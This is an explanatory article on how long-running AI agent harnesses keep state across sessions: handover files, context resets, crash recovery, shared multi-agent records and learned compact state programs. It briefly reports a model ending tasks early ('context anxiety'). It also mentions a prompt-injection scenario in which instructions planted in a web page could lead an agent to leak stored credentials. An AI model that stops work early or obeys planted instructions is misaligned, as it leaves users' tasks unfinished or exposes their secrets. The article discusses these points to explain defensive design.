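AZ Computer Guru (2026) hosts what appears to be an adaptation of Anthropic's example prompts. The prompt for a later session includes the line "This is a FRESH context window - you have no memory of previous sessions." The agent must then run five commands, which show the current folder, the files in it, the project specification, the progress file and the last 20 Git commits. After that, the agent checks the status of the features. The site's prompt for the first session describes the agent as the first of many and requires it to lay the foundation for the rest.

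An example session in ZhiKe AI's summary goes like this:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in.
2. It reads the progress file and the feature list.
3. It reads the recent Git history.
4. It starts the application with init.sh.
5. It opens the application and tests the basics, including sending a message and loading an old conversation.
6. It goes back to the feature list and starts on one unfinished feature.

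The fifth step protects the agent from an inaccurate handover. If the agent broke something in the last session without noticing, the progress file will still describe the application as working, and anything the agent builds next will depend on broken code.

After finishing the feature, the agent tests it, changes "passes" to true, commits the code and adds a note to the progress file. The session then ends. According to the demo's page on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, each coding session takes an estimated 5 to 15 minutes, and all 200 features take many hours.

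Without instructions on how to test, Claude sometimes checked a feature by sending a request straight to the server, which can succeed even when the page is broken. The engineers gave it Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a web browser, and told it to test the application as a person would. This helped a great deal, but Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes and missed some bugs that involved them.

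A detailed handover can also pass on mistakes. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic engineers Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe initializers that listed hundreds of features and so committed later sessions to bad design decisions. For this reason, the planning agent in a later harness wrote only a high-level specification.

The basic idea works without a special harness. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes how a researcher used Claude to translate a paper's proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. He had Claude keep a to-do list in the project's repository so it could track its progress after a compaction.

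### Context resets and early wrap-up

In a context reset, each session starts with an empty transcript and a written handover. This saves space, as compaction does. Anthropic also used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Engineers call this "context anxiety", though the name describes a pattern in the model's output and not necessarily a feeling.

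In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic reports that compaction wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from doing this, because a compacted session isn't a clean slate. Since each call is stateless, the habit must depend on something in the prompt, and a summary of a long session may be enough to trigger it. Resets worked better, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, and each new session used tokens to work out the state of the task. They also depended on the handover containing everything the next session needed.

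With Opus 4.5, the habit largely disappeared. The next harness therefore had no resets. Each agent ran as one continuous session, and the harness compacted the history when necessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". (In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson put the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Both of Anthropic's written accounts say Opus 4.5.)

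The engineer also removed other parts of the harness. The version for Opus 4.5 had a planner that wrote the specification, a generator that built one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tested each feature in a browser. Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without having the work divided into features, so he removed that division and had the evaluator test the application at the end. He kept the planner because the generator built a smaller application without it.

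The evaluator still caught serious gaps. When the agents built a music production program, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

So a workaround for a flaw in a model's behavior may be useful for only one generation of models. I expect the handover files to stay useful for longer. A better model may no longer stop before the work is done, but a new session will still have no information about what the previous one did unless its prompt or files contain it.

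The simplified harness still kept its shared state in files. Prabaker and Wilson recommend leaving whoever continues the work a dated log of what the agent tried and whether it worked, along with an up-to-date description of the project's structure.

This evidence comes from engineering reports by the company that sells the models, not from controlled trials. In the best-documented comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the game ignored the keyboard. The harness produced a working game but cost about $200 over six hours, more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Each was run once, and the harness had a planner, an evaluator and far more computation, so the result can't show how much any one part contributed. The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by removing several parts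 at once, which made the results worse without showing which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and judged the effect by looking at the output.

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic called the design in its November 2025 post "one possible set of solutions", had tried it only on web applications, and didn't know whether one general agent or several specialised ones would work better.

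### Managed Agents: separating the log, the harness and the workspace

Handover files protect a project if a transcript is lost, but not if the machine holding the files is lost. Anthropic ran into this problem with Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. At first, Anthropic kept each agent's records, harness and working files in one container, an isolated environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed.

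Failures were also hard to diagnose because a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To investigate, an engineer had to open the container, which often held the customer's data.

The 2026 design splits the agent into three parts:

- The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened. The harness can add events to it but doesn't change old ones.
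- The harness calls the model, passes on its tool requests and writes events to the log.
- The sandbox is the workspace where the agent runs code and edits files.

The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The same interface works for a container, a phone or a game emulator, and an agent can use several workspaces at once.

Separation also improved security. In the old design, passwords and access tokens were in the same container as the code Claude wrote, so an attacker who slipped instructions into a web page only had to get Claude to reveal those credentials. The new design stores them where that code can't reach them.

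### Recovering from a crash

Suppose the toner agent runs on this service, and its harness crashes just after a stock count.

1. Before the crash, the harness had written the model's request for a count and the result, 3 cartridges, to the session log with a function called `emitEvent`.
2. The service starts a new harness and gives it the session's identifier, using `wake(sessionId)`.
3. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)`.
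4. It builds a prompt from the logged events and calls the model.
5. The model continues from the stock count, and the harness adds the next event to the same log.

The model keeps no state between calls, so it has nothing to recover after the harness crashes. If the new harness builds the same prompt the old one would have built, the crash doesn't affect the next call.

A crash is harder to handle if it happens after the harness submits an order but before the harness logs the result. The log then contains a request with no outcome, so the agent has to check the supplier's list of orders before it resumes, as it did when the website stopped responding.

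If the sandbox fails instead, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model. The model can try again, and the harness sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. But the log doesn't contain a copy of the old workspace, so files that existed only in that workspace are probably lost. This is another reason for a coding agent to commit its work often and push it to a repository outside the sandbox.

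### Why the log is not the prompt

The log can be much longer than the context window because the harness doesn't have to send all of it to the model. The harness can fetch a range of events with `getEvents()`, then shorten, rearrange or summarise them before building the prompt. It might continue from where it last stopped reading, or go back to the events just before something went wrong.

This makes compaction less risky. The toner agent's summary lost the manager's rule about orders above $500, but the log would still have contained the manager's message. A later harness that summarises better could also build a better prompt from the original events.

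But the log is as prone to memory blindness as any other store. Even when the log is complete, the model may not look up a rule in it, because nothing in the new prompt indicates that the rule exists.

Anthropic separated storage from prompt-building because its engineers couldn't predict what future models would need. The resets had already shown how quickly those needs can change. The storage service therefore guarantees only that the log is durable and readable by the harness, which handles everything else.

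### Restarting, replaying and swapping parts

Statelessness causes problems when a harness leaves something out of the prompt, but it makes the rest of the system much easier to run. Any copy of the model, on any server, can answer the next call. The harness also stores nothing that has to outlast it, so the service can run more agents by starting more harnesses.

Sessions can also start faster. In the old design, every session had to wait for a container, even if the agent never used one. Now the harness can call the model as soon as it has read the log, and it sets up a container only when the model's output calls for one. The median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

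A saved prompt can also be sent again, with or without changes. The locking and project-plan experiments both relied on this. Such tests would be much harder to run on a system with hidden memory, because each trial could affect the next. Developers can use the same method to investigate a failure, but they may need several attempts to reproduce it because the model's responses are randomly sampled and may vary.

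Resending the toner agent's old prompt is harmless, but carrying out the resulting tool call again would place a second order. A harness that replays a session should therefore use the logged tool results instead of running the tools again.

Developers can replace the harness, the sandbox or the model without losing the session, although a new model may not be able to read the encrypted reasoning in the session.

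### Sharing state among many agents

When several agents work on one project, each needs to know what the others have done, which changes as they work. Anthropic faced this problem in August 2026, when dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

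The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose platform solved the problem, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work.

Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of mathematical statements, each linked to the smaller ones needed to prove it. An agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, or split a hard statement into easier ones for other agents. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so many agents can work at once without editing the same file. Using Prove2Me, the agents finished in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 theorems that the final proof uses.

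The graph kept the agents' information current. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an evening when the platform marked an important theorem as proved at 9:40. By 9:43, three agents had noted the theorem's new status in their reasoning, within 25 seconds of one another, without having to hear about it from the agent that finished the proof.

A status like "proved" is trustworthy because Lean checks the proof, regardless of what an agent writes about it. Other entries in the shared records were only opinions. On the morning of that day, the agents' shared plan listed one to three weeks of remaining work on that part of the argument, but the agents finished it that evening. One agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, although its proof needed a result that was expected to take months. Another agent caught the mistake by checking the mathematics. Agents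 also usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with far more agents and simpler tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, in which a lead agent assigned work to the other 999. Each agent had its own sandbox and Git branch. They shared a main Git branch for finished proofs and a Postgres database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded completed work.

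A database is better than an ordinary shared file for 1,000 agents claiming tasks, because it can handle many simultaneous writes and allow only one of two competing claims to succeed. With a shared file, two agents could overwrite each other's changes, as can happen with Letta's shared memory blocks. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents, which kept everything on one machine, had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

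Anthropic reported that the team of 1,000 agents shared state and finished in 28.7 hours, while a team of dozens shared state for 11 days. The larger team used a third as many output tokens as the smaller one and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

The November team started well ahead, with a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so these figures don't show that a plain database works better than Prove2Me. The run does show that agents with a recent model can organise a large project with general-purpose tools, without a platform designed for the task. That fits the history of context resets, although here the agents still needed a shared record, in a simpler form.

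The lead agent also received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. 

Mathematics in Lean is an unusually favourable case, because the work divides into pieces and a program can check each one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other like tools, with clear requests and results, but do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

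*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison, between teams of agents that shared a directory and agents that worked on the same problems independently. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team that shared its findings did as well as four times as many independent agents. In another test, agents had to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working alone. But independent agents could do better when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

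## Learned state programs: replacing the transcript with a small record

The handover files in Anthropic's harnesses hold whatever an engineer or a model expected the next session to need. Sending the full transcript is the safe default, but much of it may be useless by the next step. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the least a prompt can carry while the agent still performs as well as with its full history. They replaced the transcript with a small record that a program updates after every step, and they found these programs by automated trial and error.

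### What the record has to preserve

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, give the question a precise form. Two histories can share one record if every possible future calls for the same responses after either of them. Suppose a coding agent has been investigating a time-zone bug and has only two things left to decide: which file to edit, and whether a function should return times with or without a time zone. It could have explored the project in six different ways, but these six histories lead to only four different pairs of answers. The record needs to distinguish those four cases and nothing else. If the histories fall into N such groups, the record needs at least

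log₂ N bits,

which is 2 bits here. A record is sufficient if it keeps all the distinctions that matter, and minimal if it keeps no others. For real work the number is usually impossible to calculate, since nobody can list every possible history and future of a software project.

An agent that loses a required item rarely recovers by guessing. In one test by Mehrotra and colleagues, four models had to recall stored values, but the harness kept only half of the values they might need. When the required value was missing, the models answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Restoring it raised this to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length lowered it to 0%. In another test, even with space for all 16 results that later steps could use, a rule that discarded the least recently used results scored 41.0%, compared with 93.4% for a rule that kept those 16.

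### The update rule

Chittepu and colleagues compute the record like this:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The program φ takes the old record sₜ₋₁, the agent's last action aₜ₋₁ and the new observation oₜ, and returns the new record sₜ. The record starts empty. The agent then chooses its next action using the new record and the task description, without the transcript.

The rule is recursive, meaning that it builds each record from the previous one. Chittepu and colleagues consider this necessary because a program that started from the whole history each time would force the harness to keep it, which they want to avoid. This reason is slightly weak, since a log is easy to store on disk and only the prompt has to be small. But recursion also limits the work in each update, because the program handles one new step however long the run has been.

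*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) studies rules of this form in control theory. A record loses nothing useful if it predicts both the reward for each action and its own next value as well as the full history would. The corridor robot's four probabilities meet both conditions, but a record of the last few observations may not. If the toner agent remembered only the past five days, it would forget an order it placed six days ago.

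A language model can also write the record, but it makes mistakes that are hard to undo. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) had models rewrite a short description of what was known so far after every step and act on that alone. Success fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with using the full history. In a code-breaking game, for example, a model could wrongly conclude that the code had no repeated characters, and the error then stayed in the record. With the full history, a model can detect such a mistake earlier and work out the right answer again.

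Training helps models work from a small record. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for writing informative records, the performance gap between using those records and using the full history shrank from 21% to 8% on a coding task. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to keep rewriting one compact state. On sets of 16 questions, it scored 3.5 times as high as a model twice its size without this training.

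Chittepu and colleagues use ordinary Python programs instead. A program needs no extra model call and can't introduce a random error that then stays in the record. It can have a bug, but a developer can read the code and fix it.

### Three tests of sufficiency

How can we tell whether a record is good enough? Let J_full be the agent's success rate with its full history and J_φ its success rate with the record. Chittepu and colleagues compare three tests:

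- **Same actions.** At every step, the agent must choose each action with nearly the same probability as it would with the full history. B is the total difference in these probabilities over the run.
- **Same success rate.** The gap |J_full − J_φ| must be small, in either direction.
- **No worse success rate.** Only a drop, J_full − J_φ, counts against the record.

They prove that

J_full − J_φ ≤ |J_full − J_φ| ≤ B.

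A record that passes the same-actions test at some tolerance therefore passes the other two as well, but the reverse isn't true.

The same-actions test is stricter than necessary. One agent may look for a mug on the shelves first and another in the drawers, and both may find it. The test is also impractical for a commercial model, because a single changed action leads the agent into situations that the full-history agent never meets. Requiring the same success rate would rule out a record that improves the agent's performance, as a small record easily can when a long transcript confuses the agent. Chittepu and colleagues therefore chose the last test. It accepts the most records, so the smallest record that passes it is no larger than the smallest that passes either of the others.

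But agents with the same success rate can do different amounts of work. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, cut the context of agents doing planning tasks to a fifth of its length by dropping old turns. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with the full context and 85% with the shortened one, not a significant difference. But its lookup calls rose from 21.0 to 63.9, because it kept fetching facts that the harness had dropped.

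### How the search finds a program

The search treats programs somewhat like a breeding population. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, serves as the agent, diagnoses the failures and writes the programs. For each family of tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, the search goes as follows:

1. It starts with a simple program that just collects the history.
2. It picks one existing program to revise or two to combine, favouring those with high scores.
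3. The model compares runs that used those programs with full-history runs and lists the information that was missing. It then writes a new program.
4. The agent attempts the training tasks with the new program. The program passes if success is at least 90% of the full-history rate and the prompts are shorter than with the starting program.
5. If it fails, the model gets up to three chances to repair it. The best version joins the population.

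The score is J_φ − 0.0005T, where T is the average number of input tokens, so 100 extra tokens lower the score as much as a drop of five percentage points in success. The search ran for ten rounds per family on ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, and five on *ScienceWorld* (2022), which has school-science tasks on topics such as electricity and plant growth.

Trial and error was necessary because the model's first program passed in only two of the ten families. Across all the searches, the best program so far improved 26 times, 16 of them after a repair. The searches took 5,948 practice runs, plus 17.7 million tokens for diagnosing failures and writing code. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) applies a similar search to the long-term memory of personal assistants, starting from programs as simple as one that stores nothing.

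### What one program keeps

The program for the simplest household tasks, which involve finding an object and putting it somewhere, has 278 lines. It looks for fixed phrases such as "you arrive at" and "you see". Suppose the task is to put a mug on the desk, and the room also has two shelves and a drawer. A run could go like this:

| Newest observation | Record afterwards |
|---|---|
| You arrive at shelf 1. On the shelf 1, you see a book 1 and a pen 2. | At shelf 1. Searched: shelf 1. Still to search: shelf 2, drawer 1. Phase: search |
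| You arrive at shelf 2. On the shelf 2, you see a mug 1 and a vase 1. | At shelf 2. Mug is at shelf 2. Searched: shelves 1 and 2. Phase: pick up |
| You pick up the mug 1 from the shelf 2. | At shelf 2. Holding mug 1. Destination: desk |

The book, the pen and the vase never enter the record, because the task doesn't mention them. The list of places still to search disappears as soon as the agent sees the mug.

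Programs for other task families keep different things. One for cleaning tasks records which objects are clean, and one for a genetics task tracks each plant's stage of growth. For two families, one that involves placing two objects and another that involves an experiment on forces, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

Chittepu and colleagues tested which parts of the record mattered by hiding one kind of information at a time from the agent while the program kept updating the full record. Hiding the agent's progress through the task lowered success by 36.1 points, and hiding where it had already searched lowered it by 29.1. Hiding the goal made no difference, since the prompt states it anyway. In the cleaning tasks, success fell from 73% to 4% when the agent couldn't see which objects were already clean. The agent found the right object but then washed it repeatedly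 until it ran out of steps.

### Results

The table gives average success over three runs on tasks that the search hadn't used. The recent-steps agent got only the latest steps of the transcript, which came to about as many tokens as the record.

| Task family | Full history | Record | Recent steps | Change in input with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% | −71% |
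| Look at an object in light | 98.2% | 100.0% | 94.7% | −17% |
| Clean and place | 69.6% | 73.2% | 70.3% | −53% |
| Heat and place | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% | −69% |
| Cool and place | 74.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | −70% |
| Place two objects | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | −7% |
| Lifespan (science) | 86.1% | 91.7% | 88.9% | −48% |
| Forces (science) | 63.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% | +5% |
| Classification (science) | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% | −57% |
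| Genetics (science) | 69.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% | −38% |

Over all 254 tasks, the agent did 1.7 points better with the record than with its full history. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to +5.3, so there may be no difference, but a large overall loss is unlikely. Results for individual task families are much less certain. In the forces tasks, where the record contained the same events as the full history, success with the full history was 42%, 92% and 58% in the three runs.

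The record beat the recent-steps agent by 10.0 points overall, so its advantage comes from what it keeps and not only from being short. Nearly all of that gain came from three families of household tasks. On the science tasks, keeping the latest steps worked about as well as the learned programs and required no search.

The record also compared fairly well with model-written summaries. In a single run, it had a higher success rate in eight of the ten families than *ACON* (2025), a method that learns guidelines for summarising. Chittepu and colleagues had to rebuild ACON for these games, so its low scores, such as 25% on heating tasks, may be partly due to the new setting.

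The percentages also come from very short prompts. Full histories averaged between 260 and 561 tokens, which no current model has trouble reading. A longer, more informative test used BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where the agent must find an object within 576 steps. The full history grew to 27,500 tokens per call, while the record stayed at about 250. The program tracked the agent's position by counting its moves and turns, much as the corridor robot had to. Average input per call fell by 95%, with no significant difference in success.

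The record keeps the prompt short, but whether it saves money depends on the price of cached tokens. A BabyAI run used 1.89 million input tokens with the full history and 66,000 with the record. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading a token from the cache costs a fortieth of the ordinary price of $8 per million. Reading the transcript from the cache would cost about 38 cents, plus roughly ten cents to write the new steps to it. The record changes at every step, so the harness would pay the ordinary price for the record's tokens, about 53 cents, and save nothing. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the ordinary price, as with some OpenAI models, the record would cost about a third as much as the transcript.

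### Where the programs may not work

Text games suit this method unusually well because their messages follow templates. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lists them all, and every failed action produces the reply "Nothing happens". Messages from real tools are less regular. If the toner supplier's website changed "Order delivered" to "Your parcel has arrived", a program looking for the old phrase would leave the order marked as open, and nothing in the prompt would reveal the error.

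Each program also serves only one family of tasks, and finding one for a household family took between 456 and 888 practice runs. That is reasonable for a job an agent does thousands of times, but not for a job it does once. Within a family, the programs generalised well to rooms that the search had never used and to another model, Qwen3.5-397B. Success with that model was 1.5 points lower than when it had the full history, a difference well within chance. The programs may work less well with a weaker model, which may need facts that a stronger one can infer.

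ALFWorld is also forgiving because an agent that has forgotten what was on a shelf can go back and look. When Liu shortened the context in ALFWorld, the number of lookups didn't rise sharply as it had in the planning tasks. Success in ALFWorld is weak evidence about jobs where the agent can't observe the facts again, such as what a manager said on the phone.

The most basic limit is that the agent can't recover what the program discards. *KVMem* (2026) argues in general that if two histories produce the same record, but a later question has a different answer for each, no agent can answer correctly in both cases from the record alone. Avoiding this requires knowing the later questions in advance. These are in effect known during the search, because all tasks in a family ask for the same kind of thing. But if someone asked the household agent where it had seen a pen, it would have to look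 through the room again.

Lost evidence also makes it harder to correct a wrong conclusion. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that blames a function for a failing test. If a later check contradicts this, the agent needs to know which observations led it to blame the function and which other explanations it had rejected, but a record containing only "the fault is in this function" omits both.

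### FlowState: a small record with a way back

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that keeps the prompt small by storing named pieces of state outside it. Each piece has a type, such as a user preference or a decision by the agent, and links to related pieces and to the tool results it is based on. The prompt contains an index with the name and a one-line summary of every piece from earlier requests. It also contains the full text of the pieces the agent is currently using.

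In their example, a user has booked hotel A for $200 and wants to switch if hotel B becomes cheaper. Much later, B's price drops to $160.

1. The index lists the earlier decision to book A, and the model requests the full entry.
2. The harness adds the entry to the next prompt. It contains a link to A's cancellation terms.
3. The model requests those too, and learns that cancelling costs $80.
4. Switching would cost $240 in total, so the model keeps A and records a new decision.

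An agent with a compact record might have kept only the booking and the price, and switched. The index also reduces memory blindness, because the prompt always shows that the earlier decision exists. Old entries can't change, so when the agent revises a decision, it adds a new entry that links to the old one and keeps the decision's history.

Li and colleagues compared this with sending the full history, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off. They ran the comparison on MemoryArena, which has long tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones, and τ³-Bench, which tests customer service.

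| Tasks | Success, full history | Success, FlowState | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (MemoryArena) | 0.0% | 5.3% | −15% |
| Group travel (MemoryArena) | 0.4% | 0.7% | −44% |
| Maths (MemoryArena) | 30.0% | 37.5% | −73% |
| Physics (MemoryArena) | 55.0% | 60.0% | −52% |
| Airline (τ³-Bench) | 58.0% | 78.0% | −61% |
| Retail (τ³-Bench) | 73.7% | 81.6% | −22% |

On average, success rose by 4.55 points on MemoryArena and 13.95 on τ³-Bench, while total token use fell by 43.2% and 40.6%. The airline result is the most impressive. Several of the other gains amount to very few tasks. Physics gained one success out of 20 tasks, and travel went from one success to two out of 270. Partial progress on the travel tasks is better evidence, since the share of parts completed correctly rose from 3.1% to 12.6%.

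Li and colleagues also tested a version that put every old entry into the prompt in full instead of providing access on demand. On the shopping tasks, token use rose from 45 million to 115 million and success fell from 5.3% to 3.3%. When fixed rules created the entries from the agent's final answers, instead of the model writing them as it worked, success on the shopping and travel tasks fell to zero.

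FlowState has weaknesses that the learned programs avoid. A model writes the entries, so they can be wrong, and each lookup delays any action that depends on it until the next call. The index grows with every request, so a very long job would eventually need a way to shorten it too. The harness also discards any tool result that no entry refers to. If that result contains a detail the model overlooked because it seemed irrelevant at the time, the detail is lost for good, as it would be with a learned program.

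A complete session log like the one in Anthropic's Managed Agents would close that gap. A harness could use a learned program for the few facts that every step needs, and let the model search the log for anything else. Neither paper tests this combination, but it would remove the main objection to a very small record and add little overhead, provided the agent can tell when something is missing.
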